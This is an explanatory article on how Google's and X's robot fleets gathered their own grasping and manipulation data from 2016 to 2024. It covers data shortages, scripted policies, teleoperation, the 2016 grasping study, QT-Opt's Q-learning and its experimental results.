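# Robot Fleets That Gather Their Own Training Data: From Google's Grasping Arms to AutoRT

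## Why robots gather their own data

In robot learning, a model trained on examples controls a robot's movements, replacing rules that an engineer wrote for each situation. Between 2016 and 2024, Google and X, a research laboratory also owned by Alphabet, produced a very large number of these examples. Groups of robots practised simple physical tasks, such as lifting objects out of a bin or sorting office waste, mostly without a person steering, and every attempt was recorded. A group of robots that run the same software and pool their recorded experience is called a *fleet*. The earliest of these fleets were arms standing in a laboratory, while the latest drove around office buildings, where a language model proposed their tasks.

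### The shortage of robot data

A company that wants to train a language model can start by copying text. According to Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. One passage also yields many training examples, because the model can learn to predict the next word from any point in it.

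A training example for a robot is usually a recording of a robot attempting a task, with the camera images, the joint positions and the movement that came next. People wrote books and web pages for their own purposes long before anyone trained a model on them, but they had no reason to make recordings like these. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that somebody has to run a robot or a simulator to produce this data. The data also suits some robots better than others. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) is named after this problem, the gap between having a reusable model or dataset and using it on a particular robot.

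Rough estimates suggest that robots have far less training data than language models. Open X-Embodiment, a large pooled collection of robot recordings, holds about 1/200,000 as many tokens as a large language-model corpus, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a current vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset then reported came to about one year. The comparison assumes that a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a chatbot, which nobody has established.

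The second of Goldberg's figures has also quickly become outdated. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI declared the field "no longer limited by data" in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, based on 270,000 hours of recordings. By the time of *GEN-1* in 2026, it had half a million hours, or about 57 years of continuous recording. However, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* explains that the company relied on pincers that people wear on their hands while they work, so the recordings mostly show people's actions rather than a robot's. Chinese firms have also recorded people at work on a very large scale. The shortage in China is easing, but physical data remain orders of magnitude scarcer than language data, according to Peng (2026) in *机器人数据喷涌，但危险的信号也出现了*, a report for the business outlet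 Yicai.

Ordinary video cannot fully replace data gathered by robots. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's count, much of it showing hands at work, but software cannot yet recover exact finger movements from a flat image. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Ajoundani, 2026) argues that even a perfect reconstruction would lack motor commands for the robot's body and any signal of how well the task went.

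Simulation is the other candidate, and the case against it is weaker than Goldberg suggests. The objection is that gripping depends on friction and tiny deformations that simulators get slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. But *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020), a review by Google and X researchers of their own projects, describes a grasping system that learned only in simulation and then succeeded in 70% of real grasps. After 5,000 real grasps it reached 91%, a level that had previously taken more than 500,000. Simulation therefore greatly reduced the need for real data, at least for grasping from a bin, but did not remove it.

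### What one attempt records

An *episode* is one recorded attempt at a task, such as an arm reaching into a bin for a cup, closing its gripper and lifting. It runs from the first movement to success, failure or time-out. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google's first fleet recorded episodes. The computer stores a camera image and the gripper's position at every time step. After the gripper closes, the system checks whether the gripper is holding anything and labels the whole episode a success or a failure. Roboticists call this *self-supervised collection* because the robot's own equipment supplies the label and no person has to look at the pictures.

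A *policy* is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. If an image shows the cup to the left of the gripper, a sensible policy moves the gripper left. An engineer can write a policy by hand, or a neural network can learn one.

The network can learn it in two main ways. In imitation learning, it copies recorded movements, so the recordings must show the task done well. In *reinforcement learning*, it learns from a reward signal which actions lead to success. The arm gets a reward of 1 if it ends the episode holding the cup and 0 if it does not. The record doesn't show which movements led to the result, so the algorithm has to work that out by comparing many successful and failed episodes. Google's arm teams did this with a Q-function, a learned estimate of how much future reward an action will bring.

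Suppose the arm ran a clumsy policy in January and a better one in February. For the policy being trained in March, both months are *off-policy data*, meaning experience that a different policy gathered. Some reinforcement-learning methods can use only the newest policy's attempts and must discard the rest. Off-policy methods can use all of it, which Ibarz and colleagues estimate reduces the data required by roughly a factor of ten. When each example takes several seconds on a real robot, that reduction largely determines whether a project is feasible.

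An arm on a stand can only handle the objects somebody puts in front of it. A *mobile manipulator* is an arm on a driving base, so it can leave the bin, go to a kitchen and find a different cup on a different counter. It therefore collects more varied data, and works in places where people also walk around.

### Three ways to gather episodes

Google's fleets used hand-written programs, learned policies and human operators, in different proportions, to move the arms during recording. The mix determined how much human time each episode took and how useful the episode was afterwards.

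A *scripted policy* is one written by hand. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in its appendix. The program looks up the position of a cup once and moves the gripper towards it. It begins to close the gripper within 5 centimetres of the cup, closes it fully within 2, and then lifts it by 25. Because the program doesn't check the position again, it misses if the cup rolls away. Once the script is written (here a language model produced the first draft and people corrected it), people mostly just have to watch the robot. The movements vary little and most attempts fail, but a script can run for months. In QT-Opt, Google's 2018 grasping project, a scripted policy collected 200,000 grasp attempts, of which 15 to 30% succeeded.

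A *learned policy* needs no new script for each task, and it can correct its movements if it keeps receiving new camera images. Its performance depends on how closely its surroundings resemble its training data. AutoRT used RT-2, a Google model that turns images and written instructions into movements, but RT-2 seldom succeeded. Ahn and colleagues attributed this to surroundings and objects that differed from those in its training data, and they ran it less often as a result.

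In *teleoperation* a person controls the robot directly, usually to record a demonstration. Goldberg compares it to puppetry. The recordings suit the robot because the robot itself made the movements, and the operator can attempt tasks for which no program exists. But each robot needs its own operator throughout. Goldberg says eight hours of this work yield eight hours of data, and *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) repeats his figure. The yield may be lower, since a manager at a Chinese technology company told Peng that eight hours of work often leave about one hour of usable recordings.

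Some of the loss comes from the operators, whose recordings include hesitation, poor movements and failures, as the review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) notes. Peng (2026), in *机器人低质数据泛滥*, describes an experiment that revealed a less visible fault. Engineers at a data supplier had operators pick up blocks that lay outside the robot's initial camera view. The operators could see the blocks directly, so the demonstrations went well, but the images didn't show why the robot moved as it did. A model trained on them moved the correct way about half the time, close to chance. When the operators looked through the robot's view first, the figure rose to 100%.

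AutoRT used all three methods in one project, and so allows a rough comparison.

| Method | Human time | Episodes in AutoRT | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted policy | Writing the program once, then watching several robots | 73,293 | 21% |
| Learned policy (RT-2) | Training the model, then watching several robots | 936 | 4.7% |
| Teleoperation | One person per robot throughout | 3,060 | 82% |

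Multiplying the number of episodes by the success rate gives about 15,400 successful episodes from the script, 2,500 from the operators and 44 from RT-2. The script thus produced about six times as many successes as the operators, despite its lower success rate. The success rates are not a fair comparison of skill, however, because the script attempted only simple picks while the operators were given deliberately varied and awkward tasks.

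How useful failed attempts are depends on the learning method. A recording of an arm missing a cup is almost useless for imitation learning, but reinforcement learning needs such recordings because it cannot rank actions without examples of some that went wrong. A script that fails four times out of five was therefore a reasonable tool for the arm teams, but it is less clearly useful to anyone who wants demonstrations to copy.

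The amount of human labor the two automatic methods need depends on the *supervision ratio*, the number of robots that one person watches. In AutoRT, each person watched 3 to 5 of the robots that drove around.

### Collecting, training and collecting again

These methods can be combined. In the reinforcement-learning projects, teams usually began with a script, trained a policy on the script's episodes, and then let that policy control the arms. They added the policy's attempts to the same dataset, trained again on the larger dataset, and put the next version on the robots.

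Robots should not switch to collecting data with a learned policy too early. An untrained policy fails almost every time, which leaves the algorithm with almost no successes to compare the failures with. Ibarz and colleagues waited until a policy succeeded in more than 20% of attempts before using it to collect data.

Even a very large scripted dataset needs a second round of collection, because a policy trained on it will sometimes favour movements that the script never included. If the scripted arm always came straight down on the cup, the data contain no evidence about pushing the cup against the wall of the bin first. The policy's estimate of that push's chance of success may be far too high, and the simplest way to find out is to let the arm try it and record what happens. In the QT-Opt work, a comparatively small number of these new attempts improved a policy that had already learned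 from a large stock of old ones.

Robots can also reuse old episodes for new tasks. Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021), in *MT-Opt*, trained a *success detector*, an image classifier that predicts from the final picture whether the robot completed a task. To add a task, a user supplies examples of the desired outcome, and the detector then relabels earlier recordings. An episode that began as an attempt to lift any object may be a good example of lifting a cup.

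Companies now call the loop a "data flywheel". *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) recommends a version in which current models also identify which skills are missing and which recordings to prioritize. Goldberg wants robots to do paid work while they record, and cites Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose parcel sorters gathered 22 years of data in four years. AutoRT ran only part of the loop because its policies did not improve as the data came in, which Ahn and colleagues list as a limitation.

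### Why practice is dangerous

A policy that repeats only what already works learns nothing new, so reinforcement learning requires exploration, often by adding random variation to the robot's movements. With this variation, the arm above the bin will sometimes press the cup into the bin's floor or drive the gripper into its side. Even without a collision, jerky movements can damage gearboxes and motors. Strict limits on movement reduce the risk, but Ibarz and colleagues warn that overly strict limits also slow learning.

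A mishap that happens once in 10,000 attempts is easy to overlook in a demonstration, but it would happen about 50 times in 500,000 attempts. A trained policy can still make an unexpected movement when something unfamiliar appears in the camera image, even after months of behaving well.

In most robot-learning experiments up to 2020, one operator stood by each robot, ready to stop it and tidy up after a failure. A fleet saves labour by giving up this one-to-one supervision. With QT-Opt, one operator looked after seven arms that ran day and night, so for much of the time nobody stood beside any given arm.

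In a laboratory, a robot's mistake is more likely to damage equipment than to hurt someone, but mobile manipulators share corridors and kitchens with office staff. Oana Jinga, co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Dexory, told Lichtenberg that a chatbot's mistake stays on a screen until a person decides whether to act on it, while a robot's mistake can hit somebody directly.

### The fleets from 2016 to 2024

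The years are those in which each project became public.

- **2016:** Google's grasping fleet, with 6 to 14 arms at a time, practises picking up objects.
- **2018:** QT-Opt applies reinforcement learning to grasping on seven arms.
- **2021:** MT-Opt extends the method to 12 tasks, again on seven arms.
- **2021:** Everyday Robots, a project that began at X, runs more than 100 mobile manipulators in Google's offices.
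- **2023:** A fleet of mobile manipulators sorts waste in three office buildings.
- **2024:** AutoRT uses language models to choose tasks for mobile manipulators in four office buildings.

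## The 2016 grasping farm: 14 arms and 800,000 attempts

Shortly before Google's project became public, Pinto and Gupta (2015) at Carnegie Mellon University showed in *Supersizing Self-supervision* that a single robot could gather grasping data with very little help. Their two-armed Baxter robot attempted about 50,000 grasps in 700 hours. They distrusted human labels because people cannot mark every way to pick up a cup, and tend to mark the handle even when the rim would work as well. Instead, software found a part of the table with something on it, and the arm closed its gripper there at a random point and angle, then lifted by 20 centimetres. A force sensor in the gripper was used to label each attempt as a success or failure. People only switched the robot on and put objects on the table.

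About 8% of the random grasps succeeded. Pinto and Gupta then trained a neural network to estimate, from a small patch of the camera image, whether a grasp at the patch's centre would work at each of 18 gripper angles. When the network guided the choice of grasp, 38% of attempts succeeded, and they added those attempts to the training data. The final version picked up new objects in 66% of attempts and familiar ones in 73%. But it chose each grasp from a single picture and, like AutoRT's scripted pick, used open-loop control, meaning it did not check again during the movement.

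Levine and colleagues ran between 6 and 14 arms at a time for two months and recorded about 800,000 attempts, some sixteen times as many as the Baxter had made. Unlike the Baxter's, their software took new pictures during the reach and revised the motion two to five times a second. In *Deep Learning for Robots*, Google's announcement of the project, Levine (2016) puts the total at about 3,000 robot-hours. That comes to roughly 14 seconds per attempt and 50 robot-hours a day. At that rate, even six arms would have been practising only about a third of the time.

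### From picture to predicted success

Each arm had seven joints, a two-finger gripper and an over-the-shoulder camera pointed into a metal bin. The bin held household and office objects between 4 and 20 centimetres long. Its sides sloped so that nothing could get wedged in a corner.

An attempt begins with a picture of the bin before the gripper comes into view. Once the gripper has moved in, the camera takes another picture. The neural network receives both, because the gripper hides some of the objects in the later one. It also receives a candidate motion, which specifies how far the gripper would travel in each of three directions and how far it would turn. In the notation of Levine and colleagues, the network computes

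*g*(*I*, *v*) = the estimated chance of success,

where *I* stands for the pictures and *v* for the motion. The estimate answers a narrow question: if the gripper makes this motion and then closes, will it be holding something? The network does not propose motions itself. A separate program has to find a *v* that gives a high value of *g*, and it does so afresh with every new picture.

### Choosing a motion with the cross-entropy method

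Google's team chose motions with the *cross-entropy method*, a search that samples candidates, keeps the best few and samples again near them. This gave better results than the simplest approach, which is to score many random motions with the network and take the best one. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) traces the method to a 1997 technique for estimating the probability of very rare events. It illustrates the method with a program that searches for a hidden ten-digit string of ones and zeros. The program makes 50 random guesses, receives only the number of correct digits in each, and makes its next guesses resemble the best ones. It settles on the correct string in three rounds.

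For the arm, a guess is a motion and its score is the network's predicted chance of success. The program draws 64 motions from a bell curve centred on the gripper's current position, keeps the 6 with the highest scores, and fits a new bell curve to them. It draws the next 64 motions from that curve. After three rounds the network has scored 192 motions.

In a simplified example with invented distances, a cup lies to the left of the gripper and the program chooses only the sideways part of the motion. In round one the 64 candidates are scattered widely on both sides. The best six would move the gripper 5, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 11 centimetres to the left. Their average is 8 and their standard deviation is 2, so round two draws most of its candidates from between 6 and 10 centimetres. This time the best six lie between 7 and 8 centimetres and average 7.5. Round three then searches within a few millimetres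 of that point. The real program does this for all directions and the rotation together.

The method needs only a score for each candidate motion, so it can handle a bin where two cups are both good targets but the gap between them is a bad one. Engineers can also exclude motions before the network scores them, which is how the team kept the gripper inside its workspace.

### When to close the gripper

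At each step the program also uses the network to predict the success of closing the gripper where it is. It divides that prediction by the predicted success of the best motion it has found. Suppose the best motion has a predicted success of 0.80.

- **Above 90%:** If closing now scores 0.75, the ratio is 94% and the gripper closes. Further movement would gain almost nothing.
- **Between 50% and 90%:** If closing now scores 0.60, the ratio is 75% and the arm makes the motion.
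- **50% or below:** If closing now scores 0.30, the ratio is 38%. The gripper is probably in a poor place and has some way to go, so the arm raises it 4 to 10 centimetres above the table while it moves, to avoid knocking into other objects.

After a movement, the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again. Levine and colleagues call these rules "somewhat ad-hoc". The rules also compare predicted success rates only with each other, so if the best motion scores 0.11 and closing now scores 0.10, the gripper closes on a grasp that will probably fail.

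### Labelling an attempt without a person

The quickest test of whether the gripper caught anything is the position of its fingers. If an object holds them more than 1 centimetre apart, the computer records a success. This works for a stapler but not for a pencil, because the fingers close almost completely around it and the reading looks like that of an empty gripper. With this test alone, the network would have learned from thousands of wrong labels that thin objects are impossible to pick up.

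The team therefore added a drop test. The arm lifts clear of the bin, and the camera takes one picture before the gripper opens over the bin and another after. If the gripper was holding a pencil, the pencil appears only in the second picture, whereas an empty gripper usually leaves the two pictures identical. Levine and colleagues give no error rate for either test. Neither test identifies the object, so the arms learned to pick up whatever was easiest rather than any particular item.

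One attempt supplies several training examples. If the gripper moves nine times before closing, the computer pairs each picture taken along the way with the displacement from the gripper's position at that moment to the place where it finally closed. Every pair gets the attempt's final label. The network thus learns to predict what happens if the gripper closes at a given place, whatever route it takes to get there.

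This shortcut assumes that two short moves have the same effect as one long move, which is false if the first pushes the cup aside. But it makes training an ordinary prediction problem, much like classifying photographs, and avoids the instability that often troubles reinforcement learning. The drawback is that the network cannot plan a helpful push. Levine did see arms separate one object from a group before grasping it, but the training method did not account for the later benefit of doing so.

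### Two months of collection

In the first attempts, the arm made one random motion and closed its gripper. Between 10 and 30% of these attempts succeeded, depending on what was in the bin, which was enough to start training without a scripted policy. About half of the 800,000 attempts used random motions. For the rest, the arms used the latest network, trained on all the data collected by then.

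Levine's announcement says the team trained a network on each day's attempts and put it on the robots the next day, but the full study reports only four updates over the whole period. As the network improved, the team lengthened the attempts from two steps at the beginning to ten at the end. By then about 70% of attempts succeeded, even though the program still made one decision in ten at random to keep exploring.

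According to Levine and colleagues, people intervened in the data collection only to swap the objects in the bins and turn the system on. Maintaining the machines took additional labour, and the study's acknowledgements thank three people for helping with it. Other researchers could later download about 650,000 of the attempts (886 gigabytes) from Google's *Grasping Dataset* page, but the files are no longer available there.

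### How well the arms grasped

The team tested the finished system on objects that had not appeared in training, including heavy tape dispensers, flat sticky notes and translucent items. In one test the robot made 100 attempts, putting each object back after lifting it. Because a robot can do well on that test by picking up the same easy object repeatedly, the team also had it empty a bin without putting anything back. It made 30 attempts per bin and repeated the test four times.

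The comparison included three other methods. One moved at random. A hand-designed system used a depth camera to separate the objects and placed the fingers across each object's narrow side. An open-loop system, similar to Pinto and Gupta's, used Google's network and training data but chose its grasp from one picture.

| Method | Failures with replacement | Failures without replacement, first 10 grasps | First 20 | First 30 |
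|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random motions | 69% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Open loop | 43% | 27.5% | 38.7% | 33.7% |
| Hand-designed | 35% | 32.5% | 35.0% | 50.8% |
| Continuous feedback | 20% | 10.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The most informative comparison is with the open-loop system, since both systems learned from the same attempts. Continuous visual feedback cut failures from 43 to 20 in 100 attempts, too large a difference to attribute to chance. The result therefore depended on feedback during the arm's movement as well as on the 800,000 attempts.

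The win over the hand-designed system is less convincing. That system's camera stood about a metre from the table and could not make out the small, flat objects left as the bin emptied. Its failure rates imply that it missed about 33 of its last 40 grasps. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many practical systems avoid this problem with a camera on the wrist. The comparison does not show that learning would beat those systems too.

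The main result held up when *QT-Opt* (2018) reran the method as a baseline. The method succeeded in 78% of grasps, close to the original 80%.

The network also learned a grasp that its designers had not programmed. It gripped hard objects with a finger on either side, but for sponges and paper tissues it often pushed one finger into the middle and pinched. Nobody had labelled any object as soft, so the network could only have learned the difference from how the objects looked and how earlier attempts had turned out.

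### Whether more data helped

To see how well the arms would have grasped after a shorter collection period, the team trained separate networks on roughly the first eighth, quarter and half of the attempts. They then tested each network on emptying bins, without putting the grasped objects back.

| Training data | Images | Failures over 30 grasps |
|---|---|---|
| First eighth | 182,249 | 47.5% |
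| First quarter | 407,729 | 36.7% |
| First half | 900,162 | 25.0% |
| All attempts | 2,898,410 | 17.5% |

Failures fell with each increase in training data. An eighth of the data, or about 100,000 attempts, was plainly too little, even though it was twice the size of the Baxter dataset. Pinto and Gupta had found that their network improved only slightly after about 20,000 grasps, but they measured how accurately it predicted the outcomes of recorded grasps, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

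The table mixes the effect of more data with the effect of richer data, because the attempts changed during the two months. Later attempts had more steps, so the last doubling in the number of attempts more than tripled the number of images. Later attempts also succeeded far more often, and a better network had chosen many of them. A cleaner test would have trained networks on random samples of different sizes from the whole collection.

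The last improvement is also uncertain because each network made only 120 attempts. The failure rate fell from 25% to 17.5%, or from 30 failures to 21, which could be due to chance. The fall from 57 failures to 21 across the whole table is much less likely to be. Levine and colleagues thought that still more data might help. The numbers are compatible with that but don't measure how much it would help.

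### Worn grippers and uneven cameras

The arms started out with the same hardware, but months of grasping wore down their fingers by different amounts. The cameras also sat at slightly different angles, and the lighting and bin position varied from arm to arm. These differences cause problems in a conventional system, which engineers calibrate by measuring exactly where the camera sits relative to the arm. An error in that measurement sends the gripper to the wrong place.

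Google's network never received the camera's position. With one fixed camera, it could have learned to match each spot in the image to a spot in the bin. The training images came from up to 14 slightly different views, so the network had to find the gripper in the picture and judge its distance from the cup. It also trained on images of fingers in many states of wear and learned to grasp with all of them. When a prediction is slightly off, the program can try to correct it using the next picture.

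This explanation is plausible, but the team did not train a comparison network on data from matched arms, so nobody knows how much the variation contributed. Ibarz and colleagues later found that, despite this variation, the policy's success rate dropped as the fingers wore down further.

### Where the method stopped working

The differences between the arms were small, and Levine and colleagues did not expect the network to work on a substantially different robot. The arms had also trained only on flat surfaces, with the gripper pointing straight down, so the researchers thought the method was unlikely to work well on shelves or in narrow compartments, where an arm has to reach in from the front. They proposed training in more varied set-ups and hoped that robots doing real work would eventually collect the data.

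In an extended version of the study, published in 2017, Levine and colleagues added a second experiment in which eight robots of a different type made more than 900,000 grasp attempts. Combining data from the two types of robot made grasping more reliable, so a new fleet could benefit from data collected by an earlier one.

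## QT-Opt and MT-Opt: reinforcement learning on seven arms

The 2016 network could not plan a push to make the next grasp easier, as Irpan and Pastor noted in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), Google's announcement of QT-Opt. QT-Opt credits a move for what it makes possible later in the attempt.

QT-Opt also gave the learned policy more control. In 2016, hand-written rules decided when the gripper closed. The QT-Opt policy chooses how far to move and turn, when to open or close the gripper, and when to stop, with a limit of 20 moves. Before each move, its input is a camera image, the gripper's height, and whether the gripper is open.

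### Credit for a whole sequence of moves

QT-Opt is a form of *Q-learning*, in which a network learns the Q-function, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the future reward if the arm makes move *a* in situation *s* and the best moves after that. A successful attempt earns a reward of 1 at the end. Each earlier move incurs a penalty of 0.05, which favours quick grasps.

A recording of a push does not contain the push's true value, because it shows only one of the ways in which the attempt could have continued. The network therefore trains towards a target that combines the recorded reward with an estimate of what comes next:

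target = *r* + γ × *V*(*s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the move, *s*′ is the situation after it, and *V*(*s*′) is the estimated value of the best move available there. The discount factor γ (gamma) is 0.9, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. A move's target value is therefore its immediate reward plus nine-tenths of the estimated value of the best next move. Researchers call this sum the *Bellman target*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

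Suppose a cup rests against the wall of the bin, and the arm can get it in two moves, first pushing it into the open and then gripping and lifting it. The success rates in this example are invented, but the discount and penalty come from QT-Opt.

- **Grip and lift:** This move ends the attempt, so nothing follows it and the target is simply the reward, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If 80% of such grips succeeded in the recordings, the network's estimate settles near 0.80.
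- **Push:** This move costs 0.05 and leaves the cup in the open, where the best next move is worth 0.80. The target is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.67.

If gripping the cup while it is against the wall works only 40% of the time, that move is worth 0.40, less than the push's 0.67, so the arm pushes first. The 2016 network would have scored the push close to zero. The 0.67 then enters the target for the move before the push, so credit for the final grasp passes back through the attempt one move at a time.

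The calculation needs only a recorded move, its reward and the situation that followed, which is why QT-Opt can use off-policy data.

In one set of tests on the real arms, lowering the discount from 0.9 to 0.7 cut the success rate from 53% to 28%, presumably because a grasp several moves away then counted for very little. Keeping the discount at 0.9 and adding the penalty raised the rate to 63%.

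### The lower of two estimates

Choosing the move with the highest estimated value can make the Bellman target too high. Suppose three possible moves are all really worth 0.5, but the network estimates them at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The search for the best move picks the third, so the target uses 0.6 instead of 0.5. Training then passes the error back to earlier moves. If the network learns only from stored data, the robot makes no new attempts that could correct it.

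QT-Opt's safeguard is to keep two older copies of the network. One is a running average of recent versions, and the other lags behind it by about 6,000 training steps. The running average picks the best next move, *b*, both copies score it, and the target uses the lower score:

*V*(*s*′) = the lower of *Q*₁(*s*′, *b*) and *Q*₂(*s*′, *b*)

If the copies score the example's grip at 0.80 and 0.70, the target for the push falls from 0.67 to −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.58. The lower score may sometimes be too low, but an undervalued move does less harm than an overvalued one because the search rarely selects it.

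On the real arms, with stored data only, this rule raised the success rate from 63% to 81%. It made little difference in simulation, where the virtual robots kept practising while the network trained. This fits the explanation that the rule matters most when the arms cannot test the network's mistakes. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also takes the lower of two estimates in a Q-learning system for 16 two-armed robots.

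### Search instead of a second network

A program can find the best next move in a board game by scoring every legal move, but it can't score every move of a gripper, which can go any distance in any direction. Many methods therefore train a second network, called an actor, to propose a good move. The two networks learn from each other's output, which often makes training unstable. Engineers can sometimes fix this by repeating the training with different settings, but at QT-Opt's scale each run took too many resources.

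QT-Opt chooses moves with the cross-entropy method, the same search that the 2016 arms used, instead of an actor. Each search has two rounds of 64 candidates. The program runs a search every time an arm moves and every time it calculates a training target. Training takes a great deal of computing because it needs a new search for each recorded move it uses.

### From the robots to the training workers

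The team split the work among many computers so that collecting, labelling and training could run at different speeds.

1. The arms save every attempt to disk and also send it to a shared memory buffer. The stored attempts filled 4 terabytes.
2. Replay jobs read old attempts from the disk and feed them into the buffer as though a robot had just made them. The buffer holds only about 300,000 moves, so at least 100 of these jobs run continuously to keep its contents varied.
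3. About 1,000 labelling jobs take recorded moves from the buffer, search for the best next move, calculate the Bellman target and store the labelled result in a separate training buffer.
4. Ten training workers, each with its own graphics processor, draw labelled moves at random and adjust the network. While the arms are practising, they load the newest version every ten minutes.

Training took up to 15 million steps, or a little over four days at the reported speed of 40 steps a second. The labelling jobs update their copies of the network at different times, so some labels come from slightly older versions. The team suspected that this mixture made training steadier because the errors of different versions partly cancel out.

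Hardware faults could stop the arms for hours when no operator was present. The network would then have trained repeatedly on the same few new attempts if training had continued at full speed, so a control program slowed it whenever new data stopped arriving.

### Four months of grasping

Seven arms made about 580,000 grasp attempts over four months. *QT-Opt* reports about 800 robot-hours in total, or about five seconds per attempt. That is very quick for an attempt of up to 20 moves, and the arms in the later MT-Opt project needed about 25 seconds, including the time to reset the bin. The 800 hours may therefore leave out part of the time the arms were running.

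Random moves would almost never have produced a grasp, because the arm now had to approach, close, lift and stop in the right order. The team therefore began with its scripted policy, which picked a random point, lowered the open gripper, closed it and lifted, with 15 to 30% success. (An appendix states that a model based on the 2016 network did this job on the real arms. In simulation, both starting points led to the same final performance.)

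The learned policy took over once it succeeded in 50% of attempts, a higher threshold than the 20% that Ibarz and colleagues later recommended. During collection it still made one move in five at random.

Each bin held 4 to 10 objects at a time. Staff replaced the objects every four hours during business hours and left the arms unattended at night and on weekends. The arms handled more than 1,000 different objects over the whole project. Ibarz and colleagues discovered that the ceiling lights had switched off automatically for part of some nights, so the cameras recorded very dark images.

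The early policies performed badly, and a simulation suggests why. The team trained networks on 300,000 moves from the script, from a half-trained policy, or from an equal mix of the two. The script and the half-trained policy each succeeded in about 30% of their attempts.

| Source of the 300,000 moves | Success after training |
|---|---|
| Script only | 20% |
| Half-trained policy only | 37% |
| Half from each | 86% |

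The script's recordings show little except the arm going down and coming up, while the half-trained policy's recordings show many poor moves in many directions. The combined data therefore includes both successful and unsuccessful moves.

Data with a high success rate can make poor training data for the same reason. *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) describes a simulation in which QT-Opt and two variants trained on recordings of a policy that succeeded in 89% of its grasps. None of the three learned to grasp reasonably well. They did better with recordings from a script that succeeded only 46% of the time.

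### How well QT-Opt grasped

The main test used objects that the arms had not handled in training. Each of the seven arms made 102 attempts, and each grasped object went back into the bin. In a second test, one arm had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects, and the team repeated this five times.

| Method and training data | Objects replaced | Emptying a bin, first 10 grasps | First 20 | First 30 |
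|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt, 580,000 stored grasps and 28,000 new ones | 96% | 88% | 88% | 76% |
| QT-Opt, 580,000 stored grasps only | 87% | – | – | – |
| 2016 method, its own 900,000 grasps | 78% | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| 2016 method, 400,000 of QT-Opt's grasps | 67% | – | – | – |

Trained on stored data alone, QT-Opt did better than the 2016 method. Letting the trained policy practise then raised its grasp success rate from 87% to 96%. The 28,000 new grasps added only about 5% to the data, but the team gradually raised their share of the training examples from 1% to 50%.

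The true success rate was probably slightly higher, because the arms labelled their own attempts with a drop test like the one from 2016, which can miss small items. When the team checked the best policy's 28 recorded failures, they found that 3 were successes.

QT-Opt also needed fewer attempts. A version trained on the first 320,000 grasps reached 78%, the level that the 2016 method reached with 900,000.

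It is less clear how much of the improvement came from crediting whole sequences, because QT-Opt differed from the 2016 method in several other ways. The policy also received the gripper's height and whether it was open, and these inputs raised success from 53% to 70% in separate, short training runs. Letting the policy decide when to stop, instead of using a hand-written rule, added another 6 points with stored data.

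*Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, a follow-up on a different robot, reports a lower success rate of 70% for QT-Opt over 210 grasps. QT-Opt was trained only on stored data and faced a harder test, in which grasped objects were not put back. A version that predicts the range of possible outcomes instead of the average, and prefers moves with less risk of a bad outcome, reached 87.6%. The cautious versions also seemed gentler. QT-Opt broke four gripper fingers during its tests, while three cautious versions broke one between them, although these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

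### Why emptying a bin was harder

The arm tended to pick up the large objects first, which left the small ones. In several rounds a small black lock got stuck in a corner and caused repeated failures. Some of these grasps were impossible for any policy, because the software kept the gripper away from the walls to prevent collisions.

The percentages imply that QT-Opt succeeded in only about half of its last ten attempts per round, while the 2016 method stayed at about 72%. The older method had removed fewer objects by then and so had more easy ones left, which means its higher rate doesn't show that it was better with difficult objects. Over a whole round, QT-Opt removed about 23 of the 28 objects and the 2016 method about 22. QT-Opt emptied the bin in two of the five rounds, and the older method in one. The gap was much narrower here than in the main test, although five rounds are too few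 to measure it precisely.

### Pushing objects apart and trying again

The team designed two tests of multi-step behaviour. In one, the bin held a puzzle of interlocking blocks that was too wide for the gripper, so the arm had to break it up before it could lift a piece. QT-Opt succeeded in 19 of 24 attempts and the 2016 method in 13 of 24. QT-Opt did better, as expected, but the difference could be due to chance.

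The other test gives much stronger evidence. A person pushed a tennis ball away the first time it was between the gripper's fingers. QT-Opt still picked up the ball in 28 of 38 attempts, compared with 4 of 25 for the 2016 method. According to Irpan and Pastor, nobody had knocked objects away like this during training.

QT-Opt could recover because it could reopen the gripper during an attempt. If an object began to slip, the next picture showed it, and the policy could let go and take a better hold. The arm also knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to grip. Nobody programmed these behaviours or rewarded them directly. The policy learned them because they made a successful grasp more likely, and the Bellman target passed the value of success back to the moves that led to it.

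In dense clutter, the policy tended to grip, release and grip again, which often worked in the end but wasted time. It could also end an attempt too soon. When it lifted a soft toy octopus by one tentacle, for example, the toy would slip out before the arm had finished rising.

### From one task to twelve

QT-Opt used more than half a million attempts to learn one skill. At that rate, a robot would need tens of millions of attempts to learn a hundred skills. With MT-Opt, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested whether attempts at one task could also help the robot learn others.

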